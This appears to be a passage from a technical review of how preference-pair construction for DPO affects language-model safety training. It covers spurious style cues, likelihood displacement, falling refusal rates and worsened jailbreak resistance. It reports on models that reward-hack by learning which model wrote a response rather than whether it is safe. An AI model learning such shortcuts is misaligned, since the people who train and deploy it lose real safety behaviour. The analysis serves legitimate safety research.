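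This is better evidence that the target model learns superficial differences than anything in the safety experiment. The labels were right by the judge's scores, and the model still did badly. He and colleagues suggest that it learned shortcuts because all the responses on one side came from a single model. They also attribute the result to training that suppresses the target model's own outputs when those are always the rejected ones. A wider score margin could explain part of the damage, because they don't say whether they matched the margins in these two datasets. But both datasets paired high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones, and the results still differed by 7.5 points, so it probably matters a lot whether the target model's responses are the chosen or the rejected ones.

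The result also shows that cross-source pairs can do damage outside safety, which Wang and colleagues' multiple-choice benchmarks could easily have missed.

### Pairs from two external models

In a fixed pair, both responses can also come from models other than the target. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) used pairs in which a small model always wrote the chosen response and an even smaller model from the same family wrote the rejected one. Its hypothesis is that DPO can improve a model even when the chosen response is no better than what that model could write itself, as long as it is better than the rejected one. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two responses.

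Their best dataset always preferred Qwen 2.5 3B's response to Qwen 2.5 1.5B's, on about 265,000 prompts. Training on it raised Tülu 3 8B SFT's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's original preference data, for which GPT-4o judged responses from a pool of strong models, cost more to produce and raised the average to 63.0.

In this dataset, the source of a response perfectly predicts its label, and this did no visible harm. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the same pairs, its labels matched the rule "the larger model wins" 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels, which the source no longer predicted perfectly, gave 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the simple rule.

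Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found nearly the opposite. They took a preference dataset whose responses came from many models and whose labels came from an LLM judge, kept the prompts, and replaced the responses with those of a fixed pair of models. They tried five pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. On OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model for which the original dataset was made, training on that dataset raised the average of four benchmarks by 4.80 points. The fixed pairs changed it by −0.14 points on average, and the best pair raised it by 0.67.

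They also tested four other target models on seven benchmarks of instruction following, maths, coding and knowledge. The table gives the change in average benchmark score, in points.

| Target model | Judged pool | Fixed pairs (mean of five) | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
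| Mistral 7B v0.2 | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The judged pool did far better than the others on the first three models. On Mistral, nothing helped much, and one of the fixed pairs (+0.80) beat the judged pool.

The two studies disagree most clearly on OLMo 2. When Geng and colleagues trained the 7B version with their Qwen 2.5 pair, it improved by 5.0 points over 11 benchmarks, compared with 4.8 with OLMo 2's own preference data. The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the disagreement, because on the four abilities that Curci and colleagues tested with the 1B version, the Qwen 2.5 pair improved the 7B version by about 6 points, compared with about 7 for the judged data.

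Geng and colleagues report a possibly relevant failure, in which pairing Qwen 2.5 72B with the 32B or 14B version made their target model worse. They suspect that DPO was teaching it to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected responses were much better than its own. The same could happen when a 1B model is trained to prefer Gemma 2 27B's responses over Gemma 2 9B's. But in the other four pairs, the rejected responses came from models with 0.6 or 1 billion parameters, so this can't be the whole explanation.

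Training settings may matter more. Curci and colleagues found that a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ often damaged models trained on fixed pairs, so they extended their search down to 10⁻⁸. Rates that low hardly change a model, which may explain some of the averages near zero. They argue that this sensitivity to the learning rate is a sign of bad data, which is plausible. Neither group trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on the Qwen 2.5 pair that worked so well for Geng and colleagues, which would be the obvious way to resolve the disagreement.

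The last column of the table reports a test of whether more generators help without a judge. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores, drew the two responses in each pair from different tiers, and always labelled the higher-tier response as preferred. This beat the average fixed pair on three of the four models. Most of the gain was in following explicit instructions. On Qwen1.5 4B, for example, the instruction-following score rose by 9.11 points, while maths and coding scores mostly fell.

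The nine generators were mostly different models from those in the fixed pairs, so their number wasn't the only change. A smaller version used only seven of the earlier generators, which makes it a cleaner test. Its results differed from the fixed-pair average by −0.04 to +0.39 points. Adding generators without a judge probably helps a little, but most of the judged pool's advantage must come from something else, most likely the judge.

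For reasoning, a fixed pair of source models seems to work well. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B on maths problems with solutions by s1-7B chosen over solutions by the smaller s1-3B. The model improved about as much as it did when trained on pairs of solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, where a checker had confirmed that the chosen answer was right and the rejected one wrong. They then kept s1-3B as the source of the rejected solutions and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones. Maths scores barely changed, perhaps because the target model was already good at maths, but science and coding scores rose steadily. A wider quality gap between the two sources thus helped here, whereas He and colleagues found that wide margins within individual pairs did harm.

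### Whether the chosen response matters most

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen response largely determines how well DPO works. Performance changed little when they varied only the quality of the rejected responses. It rose consistently when they improved only the chosen ones, and it also rose when they improved both by the same amount.

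He and colleagues similarly found that, with the margins matched, pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 beat those where it scored 6 or less by 9.35 points. But Geng and colleagues found that once the chosen responses were about as good as the target model's own, improving them further added little, and the gap between chosen and rejected responses mattered more.

Pan and colleagues support their claim with a formula for the model that DPO would produce if training reached the lowest possible loss. Suppose that the chosen responses to a prompt come from a distribution π₊ and the rejected ones, independently, from π₋. The ideal result is then

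π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · ( π₊(y|x) / π₋(y|x) )^(1/β)

where π₀ is the reference model as before. DPO makes a response more probable if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. A change in the rejected responses matters little if it affects only responses that are rare on the chosen side. But the chosen responses limit how good the result can be, because the model has little reason to move towards good responses that never appear among them.

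This formula has no term for quality, so it doesn't rule out a refusal as a high-quality response. If the labeller counts a polite refusal of the grandmother request as the best answer, refusals will be common in π₊ and DPO should favour them. A labeller who scores only helpfulness would probably mark the same refusal down. A refusal therefore counts as high quality only if someone has defined quality that way for harmful prompts.

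Even with that definition, the claim fits the safety experiment badly. The source of the chosen responses made little difference there, while replacing only the rejected ones with the target model's own doubled the mean ASR. This may be partly because some of these unchecked replacements were refusals. Since refusals are also common among the chosen responses, the rejected responses can matter here under the formula. If the target model refused exactly as often as GPT-4o, the pairs would carry no overall signal in favour of refusing, only differences in how the two models write.

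The formula still can't explain the high ASR of the models trained on cross-source pairs with GPT-4o. The rejected responses in those pairs came from the reference model, so π₋ equals π₀. With β at 1, the two would cancel, and the ideal model would be π₊, which answers just as GPT-4o does. With β at 0.1, as in the experiment, the ideal model would exaggerate whatever GPT-4o does more often than the target model. If GPT-4o refuses harmful requests more often, training should therefore produce a very safe model, but it didn't. The formula describes the end of perfect training, and a short run on 10,000 pairs can stop long before that, after the model has learned the easiest differences.

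Maths tests may also be a poor guide to how much the labels matter in safety training. Lee and colleagues built pairs from one model's solutions (Nemotron-4B), covering all four combinations of right and wrong answers. All four improved Nemotron-8B on maths, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Even choosing a wrong answer over a right one helped slightly. This may be because a wrong answer can still contain mostly sound reasoning. A scam message chosen over a refusal offers no similar benefit, so mislabelled safety pairs are likely to do more harm than mislabelled maths pairs.

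### Where the results conflict with the safety experiment

Always rejecting the target model's own responses in favour of external ones gave poor results in both the safety experiment and He and colleagues' tests. Geng and colleagues saw a milder effect when they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer a weaker 3B model's responses to its own. Its average over eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 63.2, while training on the opposite preference raised it to 64.3. Geng and colleagues disagree with Curci and colleagues about the separate case of fixed pairs of two external models.

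The safety experiment conflicts with these results on pools and self-generated data, because self-generated pairs had a lower mean ASR in it than either pool. For general abilities, He and colleagues found self-generated pairs slightly worse than external ones, and Li and Khashabi found them about equal. The safety and general-ability results can both be true, because external models can provide better explanations or a more interesting story than the target model, whereas a model with some safety training can often already decline harmful requests. For general abilities, the best arrangement was to have a judge choose between the target model's response and an external one. Wang and colleagues' safety results don't cover this arrangement, so they give no reason to think it unsafe.

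Geng and colleagues measured safety on six benchmarks. Three test whether the model refuses unsafe requests, and three test whether it resists jailbreaks. A higher score means a safer model.

| Preference data for Tülu 3 8B SFT | Refusal | Jailbreak resistance | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 90.1 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 | 89.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 | 92.6 |
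| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 | 85.5 |
| Judged pool (Tülu 3 data) | 95.6 | 79.1 | 87.3 |

All four datasets left refusal almost unchanged and made the model easier to jailbreak. Two of the fixed pairs did less damage than the judged pool, and the fixed pair with the best general scores did more. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which all four datasets share, are the cause. For the worst result, they also note that Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B version, so the preferred responses came from the less resistant model. That can't explain the Llama result, because Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B version and the target model still lost 8 points.

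These figures include a score from before DPO, which the safety experiment lacks. They show that a model can learn from thousands of fixed pairs and still refuse plain harmful requests as often as before. But Tülu 3 8B SFT already refused nearly all of them, and the training prompts came from a general-purpose dataset. Wang and colleagues used safety prompts, so the model had to learn when to refuse from the pairs.

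## What the mathematics predicts about easy pairs and similar pairs

What a model learns about refusing from a preference pair depends on how else the two responses differ. If the model can distinguish them by style, the pair may be too easy, and DPO may reach a low loss before the model has learned much about safety. This is more likely with cross-source pairs. Self-generated pairs are more likely to be too similar, in which case training can lower the probability of both responses and raise that of a third, which may be harmful.

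### Why easy pairs stop teaching

Each training step changes the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is minus the gradient ∇L. Write m for the implicit reward margin, so that the loss for one pair is L = −log σ(m). The derivative of this with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so m changes only through the target model's two log-probabilities, and the chain rule gives

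∇L = −β σ(−m) [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

The bracket sets the direction of the update, which raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) weights the pair. It is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training, when the margin m is 0, and it approaches zero as m grows, as Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO*.

Suppose that GPT-4o wrote every chosen response, the target model wrote every rejected one, and differences in style alone bring the margin to 5. The pair's weight is then σ(−5), or about 0.007, which is about 1/75 of its value at the start of training. With β at 0.1, a pair of 200-token responses reaches that margin if training makes every token of the chosen response about 13% more probable and every token of the rejected one about 12% less probable.

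Early updates raise the probability of the whole chosen response, including its decision to refuse, so the model learns the style and safety differences at the same time. The gradient doesn't inherently favour style, but the model can learn one difference faster than the other. In a toy linear model, the margin is the sum of a style part and a safety part. Each part grows with the square of its difference, because a larger difference both speeds up the learning of its coefficient and multiplies that coefficient in the margin. If the two responses differ three times as much in style as in safety, the style part therefore grows nine times as fast. When the margin reaches 5, style accounts for 4.5 of it and safety for 0.5. If the responses had differed only in safety, the same amount of training would have brought the safety part to about 2.6. The ratio of three is invented and real networks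 aren't linear, but the calculation shows how a harmless difference can use up a pair's influence on training.

The weight depends only on how far the model has moved from the reference model, not on whether it already prefers the chosen response. In the earlier grandmother example, the pair starts with a weight of 0.5 even if the target model already gives the refusal a far higher probability than the scam message. A pair that the model gets badly wrong starts with the same weight. Cherednichenko and Klypa consider DPO's weighting a flaw, and in their method the weight depends on the model's current probabilities.

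### How well style predicts the label

The risk of such a shortcut depends partly on who wrote the responses. Curci and colleagues, whose fixed pairs of generators gave poor benchmark results, describe a style cue as a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a response contains a heading. The feature is spurious if developers want the model to be indifferent to it. They define its accuracy as

Acc = P(only the chosen response has it) + ½ P(both have it or neither does)

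This is how often someone would identify the chosen response by picking the one with a heading, or by tossing a coin when both or neither have one. If headings are more common in rejected responses, they would pick the one without a heading instead, so the accuracy is never below ½. In ideal data, it would be exactly ½ for every spurious feature.

Their first proposition covers a fixed pair of generators, one of which always supplies the chosen response. It assumes that the generators answer each prompt independently. If a share p₊ of the chosen generator's responses and a share p₋ of the rejected generator's responses have the feature, then

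Acc = ½ + ½ |p₊ − p₋|

The probability that only the chosen response has the feature is p₊(1 − p₋), and the probability that both or neither have it is p₊p₋ + (1 − p₊)(1 − p₋). Adding half of the second probability to the first gives ½ + ½(p₊ − p₋), which completes the proof.

Suppose a heading appears in 90% of one generator's responses and 10% of the other's, and the first generator's response is always chosen. Only the chosen response has a heading in 81% of pairs, and in 18% both responses have one or neither does. Picking the response with the heading, and guessing when the two match, therefore identifies the chosen response 90% of the time (81% plus half of 18%). Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because the new pairs have the same bias.

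The result doesn't depend on the independence assumption in its proof. The accuracy is always ½ plus half the difference between the probability that only the chosen response has the feature and the probability that only the rejected one does. That difference equals p₊ − p₋ even if the responses tend to share features, as they will when a prompt asks for a report and both generators add headings.

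A corollary applies the same formula within any group of prompts. Suppose one generator puts headings in 90% of its answers about code and 10% of its letters, while the other does the reverse. If half the prompts are about code and half ask for letters, headings appear in 50% of each generator's responses, so the overall accuracy is 50%. The accuracy within each group is still 90%, and the model can exploit this because it sees the prompt.

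The second proposition covers pooled candidates and assumes that the generators vary from pair to pair and that the judge decides only on features that ought to matter, such as correctness or safety. The formula stays the same, except that the average of p₊ − p₋ over all pairs replaces the fixed difference, so positive and negative differences can cancel. If the spurious feature is also unrelated to the features that matter, the average is zero and the accuracy is ½.

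Suppose each pair in the heading example contains one response from each generator. If the judge chooses each generator's response equally often, the gaps of +0.8 and −0.8 cancel, and the heading predicts the label 50% of the time. If the judge chooses the first generator's response 80% of the time, the average gap is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the accuracy is 74%. A share of 80% is realistic, since GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response about that often in Geng and colleagues' fixed pairs.

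The propositions give the strength of a cue, but they don't show that DPO will learn it or that learning it harms the model. Geng and colleagues' best dataset had a perfect cue, the source itself, and still improved the model. A cue can explain the harm from cross-source pairs only if it is also easier to learn than the difference in safety.

### What happens to the cue in safety data

Curci and colleagues accept that pooling doesn't necessarily remove a cue that correlates with quality, such as length when stronger models also write longer answers. Safety data could easily have this problem. The argument below is an inference from their formula, which they don't apply to refusals, and its percentages are invented.

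Suppose one generator refuses 90% of harmful requests and the other refuses 40%. The first uses headings in 90% of its responses and the second in 10%, regardless of whether they refuse. The judge always prefers a refusal to a harmful answer, and chooses at random when both responses refuse or both comply. The more cautious generator is the only one to refuse in 54% of pairs, and the other is the only one to refuse in 4%. The judge chooses at random in the remaining 42%, so the more cautious generator supplies 54% + 21% = 75% of the chosen responses. A response with headings is therefore the chosen one 70% of the time, even though the judge makes no mistakes.

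Suppose the developer now discards every pair in which both responses refuse or both comply. Refusal then predicts the label every time, up from 79%. But the cautious generator's share of the chosen responses also rises, to 93%, and the heading's accuracy in predicting the label rises to 84%. The filter therefore strengthens both the safety signal and the shortcut. Pooling removes the shortcut only if each generator's style appears about equally often among chosen and rejected responses, and correct safety labels do not ensure this balance when some generators are safer than others.

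The same formula shows how weak the safety signal can be in cross-source pairs. If GPT-4o refuses 95% of the harmful prompts and the target model refuses 40%, refusing predicts the label 77.5% of the time. If supervised fine-tuning has already raised the target model's refusal rate to 80%, this falls to 57.5%. So the more often the target model already refuses, the less it can learn about refusing from such pairs. A quirk of style that GPT-4o always shows and the target model never does would still predict the label every time, however often the target model refuses.

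Self-generated pairs don't have this cue, since the same model wrote both responses. With a single generator, the pooled formula gives a gap of zero and an accuracy of 50% for every feature. This is too optimistic, because the formula uses each generator's average habits, while a judge picks individual responses. If 80% of a model's refusals start with "I'm sorry" and none of its harmful answers do, that phrase predicts the label 90% of the time in pairs with one of each.

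A stock apology is probably a less dangerous shortcut than a heading, because a response that opens with an apology will usually go on to refuse. The model could still learn to apologise and then help. It could also learn to apologise whenever a request sounds dangerous, since a dataset of only harmful prompts has no examples in which the apology is wrong.

### When the two responses are too similar

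Two drafts from the same model can be so alike that DPO has little to learn from them. The loss falls whenever the margin between the chosen and rejected responses widens, so it can fall while both become less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. They call displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are just as good, such as a rewording of the same refusal, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

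They demonstrated the effect with one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say something like it. After supervised fine-tuning on such prompts, they ran DPO for 100 updates on a single prompt, with one word as the chosen answer and another as the rejected answer. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell at one point from 0.85 to 0.01. After five updates, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average.

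This is less alarming in light of the later updates. By update 25, most of the probability had moved to " no", in lower case with a leading space, and by update 100 it was split between " no" and " No". With Llama-3-8B and "Sure" chosen over "Yes", words such as "Never" or "Maybe" briefly gained probability in some runs, but by update 25 "Sure" itself had gained the most in all five stable runs. Without the initial fine-tuning, only Gemma-2B shifted towards the opposite answer. Displacement appeared in all these tests, but catastrophic displacement was less common and often brief.

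A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and has another list for every word in its vocabulary. To score a word, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives their inner product. Part of a DPO update moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen word's list minus the rejected word's list.

A small example, again with invented numbers, shows how "Yes" can become more probable. Each word has two entries, one for how negative it is and one for how neutral its tone is: "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, −1) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). The direction of the update is (2, 1) − (3, −1) = (−1, 2), which points towards the positive because "No" is less negative than "Never". A step of size 0.5 in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 2.5 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. If the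 probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" start at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, they end at about 0.52, 0.005 and 0.48. The loss has fallen, because "No" is now 97 times as probable as "Never" instead of 8 times, but "Yes" has become almost as probable as "No".

Real training also changes the words' lists, which pushes the chosen word's probability up. Razin and colleagues derive how these effects balance and find that the more the chosen word's list resembles the rejected word's, the more likely the chosen word is to lose probability. They also prove that the chosen word can't lose probability in this one-word setting if the hidden embedding stays fixed. This counts against an earlier explanation by Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland, who suggested that pushing down the rejected word moves its probability to whichever words were already most probable.

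Cho and colleagues also stress that lowering the rejected response's probability can widen the margin more than raising the chosen one's. If the chosen response starts at 0.4 and the rejected one at 0.1, with β at 0.1, raising the chosen one to 0.9 adds only 0.08 to the margin. Lowering the rejected one to 0.001 adds 0.46, and its probability can fall further. This imbalance matters for short answers. Long responses start with such low probabilities that the chosen one has plenty of room to rise, so similarity probably explains more of the displacement there.

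### A similarity score for whole responses

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings at every position in the chosen response to get a total H⁺, and do the same for the rejected response to get H⁻. Their centred hidden embedding similarity score, or CHES, is

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product and ‖H⁺‖² is the inner product of H⁺ with itself. The score equals −⟨H⁺, H⁺ − H⁻⟩. It is therefore high when the chosen response has little in common with the direction from rejected to chosen, which is what went wrong with "No" and "Never". The exact formula for how fast the chosen response gains or loses probability also multiplies each pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2. CHES sets all of these to one, a rough approximation that they justify by finding more than 69% of the coefficients positive.

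The approximation worked well in their tests. They ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On all three models, the chosen responses' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose for the lowest scores. The edit distance between the two responses didn't predict displacement. UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, so pairs that are too similar by CHES also occur in pooled data.

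The score has a weakness in safety training because hidden embeddings reflect style as well as meaning. Two refusals from very different models could have a low score and be treated as a distinct pair. Such a pair would be unlikely to cause displacement, but it would mostly teach the model to imitate one style of refusing. This is an inference, as Razin and colleagues didn't use the score on pairs whose responses came from different models.

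### A safety experiment in which refusals fell

Razin and colleagues also tested displacement in safety training, using preference data meant only to teach models to refuse. They trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, on 85% of the 435 harmful prompts they took from SORRY-Bench. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the model being trained, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties.

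For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Some prompts that had drawn two refusals before training got harmful answers afterwards. Self-generated data can evidently make a model less safe, even when the judge labels refusals as better.

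Similar refusals may not have been the whole cause. When they trained only on pairs of two refusals, refusal rates fell as before, which fits the "No" and "Never" explanation. But refusal rates also fell in the same way after training only on pairs of two non-refusals. If probability simply moved from two similar responses to their opposite, those pairs should have increased refusals. The learning rate may have contributed. They used 5 × 10⁻⁶, the highest of five rates at which the loss still fell, which was ten times the rate in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

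Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss prevented the drop in refusal rates. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores did better, raising refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% also did this, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. The low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one non-refusal, so a developer might get much of the benefit by selecting such pairs directly, without computing embeddings.

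The filter may also have succeeded partly because it shortened training. It kept 5% of about 370 pairs, which is 18 or 19, less than one batch of 32. One pass over them is a single update, compared with about 12 for the full dataset. That update did raise refusals, so the remaining pairs were clearly useful for training. But the comparison didn't include a random 5% of the pairs, which would have shown how much of the harm a shorter run avoids by itself.

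The last remedy used responses from many models instead of the target model's own. People had labelled these responses as refusals or non-refusals, and each pair matched a random refusal with a random non-refusal. Training on these pairs caused no displacement and no loss of refusals, so data from several models were safer here than self-generated data, the reverse of Wang and colleagues' result. But the source of the responses wasn't the only difference, since every pair contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal and the learning rate was five times lower.

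The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Wang and colleagues started from base models that had only supervised fine-tuning and may have refused less often. They also used a reward model to pick the best and worst of several drafts. If a model refuses 75% of the time and its drafts are independent, two drafts will both refuse in 56% of cases, but eight drafts will all refuse in only 10%. Refusals cluster on the same prompts, so the 10% figure would be higher in practice. Still, self-generated data should work better when the developer samples enough drafts to find a real contrast in safety, and finding one gets harder as the model gets safer.

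### Later work on displacement

Displacement doesn't have to weaken refusals in safety training. Cherednichenko and Klypa saw displacement on Gemma-2 after training on PKU-SafeRLHF, whose responses came from other models. It appeared under both DPO and SafeDPO, a variant that swaps the labels if only the preferred response is unsafe and discards pairs in which both are. Yet both methods were among the best at preventing harmful answers, though they increased over-refusal and lowered quality. Most of the lost probability probably went to other refusals, which would be benign for harmful prompts but could be bad for harmless ones. Cherednichenko and Klypa link the over-refusal and lower quality to displacement, but they compare whole training methods, so the link is only suggestive.

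Researchers also disagree about the cause. According to the overview in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several groups blame pairs of similar responses, though they measure similarity in different ways. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) instead attributes displacement to the implicit reward, which doesn't properly account for all the responses outside the pair. The explanations are compatible because the loss doesn't constrain where the missing probability goes, and similarity may affect that.

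Some later methods change the loss to limit displacement, including *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), which weakens the downward push on the probability of rejected responses, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026). *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used a supervised term that largely suppressed the fall in the chosen responses' probability, but did not test whether that probability would have fallen much without the term.

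Discarding the pairs that cause displacement may also waste useful data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs and training on them differently, and its method beat earlier remedies for displacement when used to train Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback is a dataset for general ability, where two similar answers can still differ in a detail worth learning. In a safety dataset, both answers may be good refusals, and dropping such a pair often loses much less.

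## What measurements of the data and of training show

If target models learn which model wrote a response instead of whether it is safe, the loss should fall unusually fast, and a simple classifier should tell chosen responses from rejected ones. Researchers have observed both, and have also found that trained models copy the style of the chosen responses. They haven't shown that this shortcut causes the high attack success rates (ASRs) in the safety experiment, because cross-source pairs differ from the other data in several ways.

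### How fast the loss falls

Wang and colleagues compared the training loss for two of their seven kinds of data. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the target model wrote the rejected ones, the loss dropped to almost zero within the first few steps and stayed there. With self-generated pairs, the loss fell slowly and remained fairly high. They describe the first pattern as reward hacking, in which a model meets its training objective in a way the developer didn't intend.

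A low loss alone doesn't show this, because a model that had learned to refuse would also have a low loss on pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer. How fast the loss falls is more informative. One pass over the 10,000 pairs takes 1,250 updates at a batch size of 8, so every pair in the first few steps is new to the model. It can't have memorised them and must have found a difference that holds across nearly all the pairs.

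Refusal is unlikely to be that difference. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that GPT-4o refuses 95% of the prompts and the target model refuses 40%. If the two refuse independently, both responses refuse or both comply in 41% of pairs. A model whose margins depended only on refusal would have a loss of 0.693 on those pairs, and its average loss couldn't fall below about 0.37. A loss near zero requires a cue present in almost every pair, and the generating model's style is the obvious candidate. General writing quality is another, since the target models had been through only a single pass of supervised fine-tuning.

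The slow fall in loss on self-generated pairs is harder to interpret. The model may be learning something subtle about safety, but the loss would also stay high if the best and worst drafts were both good refusals, because the reward model's choice between them would then be partly arbitrary.

### Telling chosen from rejected responses

Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to score chosen responses 1 and rejected ones 0. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the scores clustered tightly at the two ends, with almost no overlap between chosen and rejected responses. The scores overlapped much more on self-generated pairs.

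The paper doesn't state what the classifier takes as input, which could be word counts or a language model's embeddings, for example. It also doesn't state whether the classifier was scored on responses outside its training data. This matters because a linear classifier with enough input features can separate its own training examples even if the labels are random.

The result is still plausible, because language models are easy to tell apart by their writing. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a text. On new responses from five chat models, including GPT-4o, it was right 97.1% of the time. Shuffling the words hardly lowered its accuracy, so word choice alone identifies most of the texts. When they instead varied the sampling method of a single model, the classifier could tell two methods apart at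 most 59.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Self-generated pairs therefore contain few differences that a classifier can use, other than those the reward model selected for.

Separability measures how easy the label is to predict, but not whether safety or style makes it easy, so high separability isn't bad in itself. A dataset in which every chosen response refused and every rejected one complied would probably also be very easy to separate, because refusals share a lot of wording. Razin and colleagues' best filter kept mostly pairs of this kind, and training on them raised refusal rates.

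### Is moderate separability best?

Wang and colleagues plotted ASR against the classifier's loss for each combination of target model and dataset. They report that ASR was high when the loss was extremely low, lowest when it was moderate, and higher again when it was high. They call the moderate range a "sweet spot". They suggest that the least separable pairs may differ too little in safety or have contradictory labels.

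The plot has either 42 or 36 points, because its caption mentions seven datasets but the text lists six, leaving out the human-labelled data. The points are far from independent, since each way of building pairs contributes six, one for each model. The high attack success rate at one end of the plot is well supported, because all three cross-source datasets did badly on all six models.

The rise at the other end depends on very few kinds of data. If separability had nothing to do with safety, and the seven datasets ranked in the same order of separability for every model, the safest dataset would still have a five in seven chance of falling between the two extremes. Wang and colleagues report no statistical test of the curve. The rise could also reflect noisy human labels if the human-labelled pairs are the least separable, which is plausible because small models of the same family wrote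 both responses.

The evidence that pairs can be too similar is better, but it concerns chat, not safety. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from Llama 2 7B Chat. Training the model on the two responses with the largest gap in reward-model score raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 12.57% to 22.36%. Training it on the two most similar responses, judged by wording and probability, raised the win rate to only 14.81%.

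### Length and formatting in fixed pairs

Curci and colleagues looked for shortcuts in general-purpose data made up of fixed pairs, in which the larger of two models always wrote the chosen response. They measured reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. (Their version of DPO divides each implicit reward by the response's length in tokens.) Averaged over target models, generator pairs and learning rates, reward accuracy was about 27% (presumably percentage points) higher for fixed pairs than for the judged pool. Margins were also higher, but benchmark scores improved less.

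They argue that the fixed pairs must contain extra cues, because the two datasets have the same prompts and the same underlying difference in quality. The second claim is doubtful, because replacing all the responses also changed the differences in quality. An LLM judge's labels are also harder to predict than a rule that always prefers the same model. If the judge chose at random in 40% of pairs, no model could exceed 80% accuracy on new pairs, however well it had learned the judge's preferences.

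Length is one possible cue. The table shows how often the chosen response was longer than the rejected one, and the median difference in characters. The last column gives the average benchmark change across Qwen2 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen1.5 4B and Mistral 7B v0.2.

| Preference data | Chosen response longer | Median difference | Benchmark change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged pool | 55.25% | +64 | +2.5 |
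| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 81.66% | +510 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81.49% | +524 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 86.96% | +723 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 47.72% | 0 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 43.84% | −8 | +1.0 |

The chosen response is the longer one in 87% of the Gemma pairs, while length doesn't help identify it in the OLMo 2 7B pairs. Yet the two datasets gave the same average improvement. Both OLMo 2 pairs also did much worse than the judged pool, so length can't be the main reason fixed pairs did worse.

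Curci and colleagues therefore examined formatting. They took answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from one of the OLMo 2 pairs and from a second pair chosen to show how extreme the problem can become. For each answer they recorded 11 features, such as bold text, bullet points and a boxed final result, but not length. They then trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on these features to tell chosen from rejected answers, and tested it on prompts outside its training data. Its AUROC was 83% on the OLMo 2 pair and 100% on the other.

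AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly drawn chosen response higher than a randomly drawn rejected one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For a single yes-or-no feature, AUROC equals the accuracy in Curci and colleagues' first proposition, ½ + ½|p₊ − p₋|. A heading that appeared in 83% of chosen responses and 17% of rejected ones would therefore give an AUROC of 83% by itself.

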